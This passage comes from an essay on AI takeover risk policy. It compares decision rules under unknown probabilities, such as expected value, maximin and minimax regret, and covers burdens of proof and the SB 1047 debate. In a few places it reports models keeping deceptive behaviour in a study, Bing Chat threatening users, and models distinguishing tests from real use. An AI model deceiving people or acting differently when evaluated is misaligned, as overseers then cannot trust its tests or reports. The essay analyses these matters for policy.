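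Bayesians can also convey some of this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because analysts can start from expert judgement and update it as they test new models. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends that analysts present a family of curves to show how confident they are in their estimates. Lohn replies that probability distributions are familiar but force analysts to assume a particular shape, usually without good reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defends even a single number, as long as forecasters state the outcome, the deadline, their assumptions and their evidence. Triplets need the same details, because a triplet for a vaguely defined "catastrophe" would be no clearer than a p(doom).

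Plausibility could also mislead the public. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive policies. But in the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997 and the absence of catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.999. A campaigner could quote the first figure and an AI company the second, and both would be describing the same lack of evidence. Anyone who publishes one figure should also publish the other.

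Belief and Plausibility also don't make experts more accurate. Lohn calls them, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and notes that analysts have had less practice with them. For takeover, they are most useful for showing how much of an estimate is ignorance, but only relevant evidence can reduce that ignorance. One study that Lohn cites found that models maintained deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. This is evidence about those models under test conditions, but experts still don't know when a future system would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

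## Rules for deciding when the probability is unknown

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, starts from a list of options and a list of states the world might be in. One uncontroversial rule is to reject an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. A law that had no drawbacks and helped a little in every possible future could therefore be justified without estimating takeover risk. Most choices about AI are harder, because a restriction that would save everyone if a takeover were coming would be a waste if it weren't. Here, Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, say that people can find reasonable rules but no single best one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

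### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Gowers used it to calculate that a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction would save an expected eight million lives. If the cut is one in a million instead, the figure is about 8,000 lives, and if it is one in a hundred, about 80 million. A cheap research programme might be worth funding anywhere in that range. But nobody can tell a government which end of the range is closer to the truth, and it needs to know that to choose between the programme and, say, a malaria campaign.

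Economists have used expected value to argue for large safety budgets without counting future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from how much people value avoiding small risks of death. At the value Jones uses, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of Jones's model support spending at least 1%.

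Shulman and Thornley also think standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which is based on the welfare of all future generations. On the longtermist argument, governments should reduce existential risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley say a democratic government can't adopt such a policy. Their approach avoids this problem, but it still requires an estimate of the risk and of how much a given policy would lower it.

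### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence seems, because eternal happiness outweighs any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same reasoning among people who consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. On this view, preventing extinction should be everyone's top priority whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion.

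Pascal's mugging causes a similar problem without infinities. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie. The mugger keeps raising the offer until the reward, multiplied by its tiny probability, is worth more than the wallet. Someone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good a reward can be seems to have to hand over the wallet.

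Takeover would be a case of this sort if the argument for acting on it combined a tiny probability with an astronomical stake. If the risk is several per cent, the argument doesn't depend on an astronomical stake. A 3% chance that everyone alive will die is an expected loss of about 250 million lives, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 3% in any given year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a 10% chance of extinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal for a worldwide halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

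Working to lower the risk is not a Pascal's mugging just because one person's contribution may be tiny. Wearing a seat belt on one short drive is sensible, even though it lowers the driver's chance of dying by far less than one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that the 3% figure has no basis. They accept that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications, which is why they don't want governments to put a guess into the formula. But leaving AI alone has the higher expected value only if the risk is low, and nobody has established that either.

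### Fat tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down even if nobody assumes an infinite loss at the start. He was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any risk whose worst outcomes are poorly understood.

If a disaster ten times as bad is twenty times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds half as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total levels off. If it is only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. This second pattern is, roughly, a fat tail. Weitzman showed that people who have to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary will end up with a fat tail, because they can't rule out that outcomes vary far more than they have seen. When he combined this with a common assumption about how much people suffer as their consumption falls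 towards zero, the expected loss became infinite. A society that took this result literally would give up nearly everything it has to avoid the danger.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result requires that assumption about suffering as well as the fat tail. If the assumption were true, people would pay any price to remove the slightest chance of extinction, for instance by asteroid, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck showed that if losses have a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman agreed that real losses have a limit, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst set it.

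The loss from a takeover has a natural limit, the death of everyone alive, unless the analyst also counts future generations. It is less clear that takeover belongs in the tail of any probability distribution, since it may not be a larger version of ordinary AI accidents. Weitzman's argument is still a reason not to leave out the worst outcome because it is improbable, since that outcome may account for most of the expected loss.

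### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. B seems the obvious choice if you know nothing about the odds, but you might well prefer A if you knew you had only a one in ten million chance of being shot.

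The precautionary principle is vague, and Gardiner used maximin to give it a definite meaning. In the mildest version, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. In the strictest version, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public without first proving it safe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject the strictest version because regulation can do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. The European Union's version requires officials to weigh the costs of acting against the costs of not acting, so it is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in international law the principle has already spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and could therefore require states to regulate AI.

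Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the people choosing care very little about what they might gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky options include outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster writes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept this requirement, though they disagree about much else.

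People could clearly hardly accept a takeover. The probabilities are also unreliable, although Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually name a range, such as 1% to 5%. For takeover, published estimates run from less than one in a million to more than 90%, so a range doesn't help much. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. Many AI researchers think it is, but someone who considers it as far-fetched as an alien invasion can reject the whole argument for that reason.

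The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice fewer of these gains. Scher and colleagues would let people keep today's models and continue developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They admit that their plan would still give up some benefits, which might matter a great deal to a patient with an incurable disease.

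If the gains really are negligible, maximin is trivial, because anybody would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. If the gains are large, Rawls's justification no longer applies, and anyone who still wants to use maximin has to explain why avoiding the worst case should come before everything else. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent whatever it took to eliminate even one of them, it might have nothing left for extremely bad events that have a 90% chance of happening.

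Economists also object that only people with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, while maximin is meant for situations where they are unknown. He accepts the objection when the probability is known to fall within a certain range. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin would mean ignoring how small that chance is.

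Other critics doubt that any formula can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that precaution consists of many different practices, like those of navigators, and that no single rule covers them. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, examines the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely enough to use.

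Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. If two options have similar worst cases, he would choose the one whose best case is far better, which is the reverse of maximin. He favours strong protective measures where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he mentions AI as an example. He also warns regulators not to overlook the "miracles" that a new technology might bring.

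### One decision under three rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. A government can allow the development of superintelligence or restrict it, and development would turn out either safe or disastrous. Under a restriction, dangerous systems would not take over but would still do damage, which the −50 represents. Regret is the difference between an option's value and the value of the better option in the same state.

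| | Development would be safe | Development would end in takeover | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Restrict | 0 | −50 | −50 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that development would end in takeover. The expected value of allowing development is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and the expected value of restricting it is −50*p*. Restriction is better when *p* is above about 1.04%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so a government would allow development if it believed the superforecasters and restrict it if it believed the experts. Those estimates are for extinction, so they fit the example only loosely.

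The threshold is no more reliable than the payoffs used to calculate it. If safe development is worth +100 instead of +10, the threshold rises to 9.5%. If a takeover counts as −10,000, it falls to 0.1%. People who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about the policy if they value the outcomes differently.

Under maximin, the government restricts development, because −50 is better than −1,000. Minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, leads to the same choice, because 10 is less than 950. Neither rule uses *p*, so the answer would be the same even if the chance of takeover were one in a trillion. Both results depend on including the takeover column. Anyone could use the same method to justify banning any technology by adding a column in which it destroys the world, which is why Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic.

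The two rules give different answers when the possible gains are large enough. If safe development were worth +1,000, the largest regret would be 1,000 from restricting and still 950 from allowing, so minimax regret would select development. Maximin would still select restriction, because it compares only the worst case of each option.

Another option is to treat all states as equally likely when nobody has a reason to favour one. With two states, takeover and no takeover, *p* is 50%, which makes restriction clearly the better choice. But the result depends on how someone divides the states. Splitting takeover into four kinds would raise its total probability to 80%. Sunstein considers the rule essentially arbitrary.

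### When restriction adds risk

Critics of Pascal's wager reply that some other god might punish people who believe out of prudence. Similarly, restricting AI might itself cause a catastrophe. For example, careful companies might obey the law while a careless one abroad carried on. Winter and Bullock also suggest that powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

A third column in the table can represent this possibility, a world where development would have been safe but restriction leads to a takeover. The payoff there is +10 for allowing development and −1,000 for restricting it. Both options now have the same worst payoff, so maximin no longer favours either. The largest regret from restricting rises to 1,010, which is more than the 950 from allowing, so minimax regret now favours development. Again, the likelihood of the new column makes no difference. A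 government that used minimax regret to justify restricting AI because of a far-fetched takeover scenario would now have to allow development because of an equally far-fetched side effect of restriction.

Expected value changes more gradually. If *r* is the chance that restriction causes a takeover when development would have been safe, the expected value of restricting is −1,000*r*(1 − *p*) − 50*p*.

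If *r* is 1%, the threshold for restriction doubles to about 2.1%. At 2% it is 3.1%, just above the AI experts' median, and at 5% it is 5.9%. So a government that accepts the experts' 3% should restrict development if it thinks its own law has a 1% chance of backfiring this badly, but not if it thinks the chance is 2%, and nobody can measure a difference that small. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which amounts to saying that this kind of backfiring outweighs the protection.

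*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes a rule for people who won't use probabilities but don't want every imaginable state to count in full. The decision maker weights each state by how far it belongs on the list of possible states, then multiplies the regrets by these weights. A residual state covers surprises that nobody has thought of. Precaution then makes sense if the risky option's weighted regret in the residual state exceeds the safe option's largest weighted regret in the known states. In the example, restriction becomes the better choice again if the third column's weight is below about 0.94 and the others have full weight.

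Someone still has to choose the weights and decide which option is well understood. The second decision may be easy for a pesticide, since farmers know what happens without it. But nobody has ever tried to stop the whole world from developing a profitable general-purpose technology, and doing so could also have unexpected effects.

### Cures, rivals and concentrated power

Precaution against AI also leads to deaths if AI would have saved people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people alive now have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. The 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone who kept the death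 rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence that goes well would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. The simple model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while his other models allow for a delay while researchers make it safer. These mostly favour delays of less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Some versions also account for how few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would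 learn fastest when they could study the real system. He warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

The model counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. The 1,400-year figure is no better supported than the takeover scenario, because we have no past cases or tested theory from which to estimate how quickly a superintelligence would defeat ageing. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, older people should want superintelligence sooner. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he would like to reach 65.

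Still, Bostrom is right that delay has a downside, and a rough calculation shows how large it could be. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths. That equals the expected loss from a 0.75% chance of extinction. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the extinction risk, the delay saves more lives than it loses when the risk is 20%, but not when it is 3%. The speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the risk, but forecasters have paid much less attention to it.

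The usual objection to one country stopping alone is that its rivals would continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Scher and colleagues largely agree about the effect of stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, limits training and stops other countries from continuing.

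*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to such a moratorium, because a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be among its victims. This works only if both governments consider the danger high. In the payoff table, a government that puts the probability at 3% gains from restriction, but a rival that puts it at 0.38% gains from carrying on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

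Enforcing a halt would also give governments more power. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what the leading researchers are working on, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, since the system would threaten freedom if it obeyed and everybody's survival if it didn't. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away, or impossible, would see only the new powers of surveillance.

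### Policies for a wide range of estimates

If every rule depends on disputed inputs, governments can look for policies that work reasonably well whatever the inputs are. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help on balance even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call their approach resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against harm from any source, such as by protecting computer networks, rather than relying on preventing anyone from obtaining dangerous AI. They consider such control brittle because a single failure can defeat it.

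Scher and colleagues say defence is not enough against superintelligence. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the better AI for a while before anyone has repaired the weak points. Resilience would clearly help in scenarios such as a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity, but it would help less against an opponent that can study the defences and wait.

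Winter and Bullock's proposal, radical optionality, aims more directly to keep choices open. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will need years to build the expertise to regulate it. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently later. Companies would report information about their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers, and governments would test models, help secure them against theft and hire far more experts. Governments could also pass some rules that take effect only if a specified warning sign appears.

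The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money on this, and they say a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be justified a thousand times over. This is an expected-value argument with invented numbers, the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. It is less worrying here because a mistake would cost taxpayers money but wouldn't stop anyone's research. If the burden on companies would be negligible, as Winter and Bullock claim, hardly anyone has a reason to prefer doing nothing. Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that better-equipped regulators will overregulate, and rely on elected politicians to restrain those regulators.

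They accept that preparation might stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. The payoff table gives an idea of when. Suppose that a government allows development but stands ready to restrict it, and let *w* be the chance that, if development is heading for a takeover, a clear warning comes and the government acts on it in time. Ignoring false alarms and the cost of preparing, this does better than restricting straight away if

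10(1 − *p*) > 950*p*(1 − *w*)

At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, preparation is better than restriction even with no chance of a warning. At the experts' 3%, it is better only if *w*, the chance of getting a warning and acting on it, is at least 66%. That threshold rises to about 91% at an estimate of 10%, and to 99.9% at MIRI's 90%. Preparation is therefore a good substitute for restriction if the low estimates are right, but if the high ones are right, it is a good substitute only for people who are extremely confident of getting a warning and acting on it.

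Scher and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that confidence. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and they want development to stop before anyone has trained such a system, because controlling its use afterwards would require much more invasive measures. Stopping may also become harder over time. By their figures, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. Inspectors would therefore have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

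Winter and Bullock's own list also leaves out expanded emergency powers. They recognise that classic loss-of-control scenarios require quick and decisive action by the executive, but they fear that a government could use those powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. That fear is reasonable, but their plan therefore lacks one of the powers a government would most need if the high estimates were right.

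The two camps could still take the same first steps. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want a treaty should support reporting rules and better-equipped agencies in the meantime, since a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries. The camps disagree about whether to start locating chips and limiting training before there is any warning.

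## How much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI

Limiting AI training before any warning sign appears restricts people because of something that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government cannot legitimately do this based on a guessed probability. Their objection is about what a government owes its citizens, so it would hold even if the guess turned out to be right.

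### The argument from legitimacy

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must justify this to them, and the justification can't depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability of extinction by AI is a belief of this kind, because forecasters can't support it with past cases, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts about similar events.
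3. Governments therefore can't use such a probability to justify costly restrictions on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think justification matters most when a policy burdens some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A small company that built its product on such a model could go out of business, and the government would have to tell the owners that a speculative future risk made the restriction necessary.

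Conscription is hard to reconcile with the demand that a government justify its restrictions in a way no reasonable person could reject. Sweden's government decided in 2017 to bring back conscription because security in the region had worsened. Reasonable Swedes could doubt that Russia would attack, nobody could calculate the probability, and the burden fell on the young. Many people would still call the policy legitimate, because elected politicians adopted it and their successors can repeal it. A parliament could restrict AI on the same grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that wars are common enough for everyone to accept that the danger exists. But they would then be arguing about the quality of the evidence, and would have given up the stricter claim that reasonable disagreement is enough to rule out a restriction.

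A fair procedure doesn't make a forecast correct. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

The first premise also leaves out the people who would bear the risk, and a government owes them reasons too. If a company's own staff think its technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the public can ask why the government allows the work to continue. The company can't prove that the risk is negligible, for the same reasons that MIRI can't prove that it is above 90%.

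Governments already restrict banks on the basis of disputed probabilities. Under the international Basel rules, banks that use their own models for credit risk must hold enough capital to cover any loss expected more often than once in a thousand years. No bank has a thousand years of records, so estimates of that loss come from models whose assumptions economists dispute. Many banks' models badly underestimated losses in the 2008 crisis. But governments can also defend the rule by pointing to the many banks that have failed, and hardly anyone's support for capital requirements depends on the exact probability.

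The case for restricting AI needn't depend on an exact probability either. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for action against extinction, gives no number. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt" for that reason. Their second premise is a good reason for ministers not to cite a p(doom) as if someone had measured it. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that the reasons behind the number, such as the difficulty of controlling what goals a system learns, are too weak to support a law, but they need a separate argument for that.

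Much of what governments do about remote dangers is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, because it costs money without restricting anyone much. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although nobody has caught the disease since 1978 and nobody knows how likely a smallpox attack is. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* gives the example of NASA, which has spent $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids. Governments could fund AI safety research for the same reason.

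Precautions can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that experts feared might resemble the 1918 pandemic. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed a rare paralysing illness. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence when a policy is more burdensome or harder to reverse, and a worldwide halt to AI development would be near the top of that scale.

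### Who has to prove what

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because it falls only on people who want restrictions. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, neither restricting AI nor leaving it unrestricted is clearly correct.

For medicines and nuclear reactors, the law puts the burden of proving safety on the company. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how this could work for AI, based on how the US regulates drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. A developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before selling its product, and would deal with the regulator at every stage of development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared a licence to release a model with the approval of a drug. It also considers licences to develop a model, since thieves could steal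 it before its release and companies often use new models internally first.

Several proposals specify what developers would have to show. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require them to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. *Safety Cases* (2024) borrows a format from six British industries, in which a company makes a structured argument that its system is safe and gives evidence for each step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours this approach because developers would have to prove safety in advance, rather than leaving others to discover failures later.

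The history of these industries supports both sides. In 1938, the US Congress required drug companies to show that their products were safe, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. But in 1954 it required licences for commercial reactors before the country had any commercial nuclear power stations. Legislators already knew from physics and from Hiroshima what radiation could do.

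Drug companies and reactor builders can meet the burden of proving safety. A drug company tests its product on thousands of patients and records what happens to them. *Taking control* (2023) cites the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should raise nearby residents' cancer risk by no more than 0.1%. If one resident in five would die of cancer anyway, this allows one additional death for every 5,000 residents. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets the goal because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how radiation affects the body. *Taking control* proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers show that it is safe, but acknowledges that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

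If nobody can prove whether a superintelligence would be safe or dangerous, it would in effect be banned if developers had to prove it safe and permitted if the government had to prove it dangerous. People who argue over the burden of proof for takeover are therefore mostly arguing about whether it would be worse to ban a safe system or permit a dangerous one.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, in 2024. *Safety Cases* notes that an early version asked developers for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. Opponents objected, in a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), that developers would have to guarantee before training began that nobody could misuse their models. Later versions asked for "reasonable care". CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, joined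 a coalition that asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't eliminate the possibility of others misusing it. Presumably it could, since drivers can take reasonable care without eliminating accidents. But courts know from experience what careful driving looks like, and they don't yet have that experience with AI.

A good reason to make developers carry part of the burden of proof is that they have the models, the test results and the money to produce more evidence. A law could require them to provide evidence about the risks they can test, such as whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and require the government to justify any restriction that goes further.

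*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments may restrict AI without conclusive evidence. It relies on Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which supports intervention where the worst case would be catastrophic but asks governments to choose the cheapest effective means. It also cites a European court ruling that authorities must put public health before economic interests when a risk is only potential. That case, *Artegodan v Commission*, supports the argument less than this suggests. The court annulled the European Commission's decision to withdraw some slimming drugs from sale, partly because the Commission had no new scientific evidence against them.

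### Waiting for evidence and producing it

Governments that wait may find that the evidence arrives late or not at all. Bengio and colleagues say the "evidence dilemma" arises because AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to study their effects on society. Researchers have solid data on harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future systems they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers might miss dangerous abilities. If this continues, the clear test results a legislator is waiting for could become harder to obtain as systems become more dangerous.

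In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues, including Narayanan, wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy", because laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more transparency from developers, possibly a register of the most capable models, and a system for detecting early warning signs in laboratories and in everyday use.

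They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses in advance. This would avoid the dispute over probabilities, because people who disagree about whether AI will ever be able to copy itself to outside servers and stay there could still agree on what a government should do if it happened. But the blueprint would do little against a system that showed no sign of danger until it was too late to respond, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

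Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before restricting AI can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies control much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

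There is also more evidence about harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one in twenty chance of disaster on each flight would still survive nine in a row 63% of the time.

Casper and colleagues take their historical examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco,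 who had helped to delay regulation but later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

These examples show that an industry can misuse a call for evidence, but they are imperfect comparisons for an AI takeover. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, after large studies found that male smokers died of it roughly ten times as often as non-smokers. The tobacco industry was disputing the cause of deaths that researchers had already counted. Climate change is a closer match because scientists predicted much of the damage before it happened, but they understood from well-tested physics how carbon dioxide traps heat.

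Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the 17 researchers of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. A note later added to the statement said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, a position close to that of Bommasani, Arora and colleagues on highly committal policy. But they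 think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

They still disagree, mostly about whether reporting should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 statement sets vague milestones and gives regulators no definite role in reaching them. Companies might object that compulsory reports would burden them or lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter laws would follow only if legislators found the reports convincing. They see little reason for a democracy to shield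 itself from information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise asks policymakers to set up developer reporting that would generate evidence for research.

Some of the same researchers then helped California define what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. But physicists could make that prediction because they understood nuclear fission. Even so, when scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion before the first test in 1945, their guesses ranged from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. Predictions about superintelligence rest on a much weaker theory.

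Bommasani, Singer and colleagues list loss of control among the risks for which evidence is growing but still unclear. They report that some experts consider such risks decades away, while others expect large-scale harm within months. They advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to that of earlier technology. For example, policymakers could compare how easily someone can get a weapon recipe from an AI model and from a search engine. This comparison does little to narrow down takeover risk, because search engines pose none and any such risk from AI would be entirely new.

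### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps against any danger they found, and be able to shut down models in their possession. Both sides in the debate said they wanted evidence, but often of different things. A person might want evidence that the harm has happened, that it could happen, or that the proposed law would make it less likely.

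Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked for all of these in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). Newsom (2024) took a position of his own in the veto message.

| Evidence that | Lofgren | Wiener | Newsom |
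|---|---|---|---|
| the harm has happened | Finds little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation | Does not claim that it has | Does not require it |
| the harm could happen | Calls the risks hypothetical | Cites a biologist, AI companies and national security experts on weapons and cyberattacks | Accepts that the threats are real, but wants a study of where AI is heading |
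| the bill would reduce it | Doubts it, because reliable tests and standards do not exist yet | Says draft standards exist and the bill allows for better ones | Doubts it, because smaller models could be just as dangerous |

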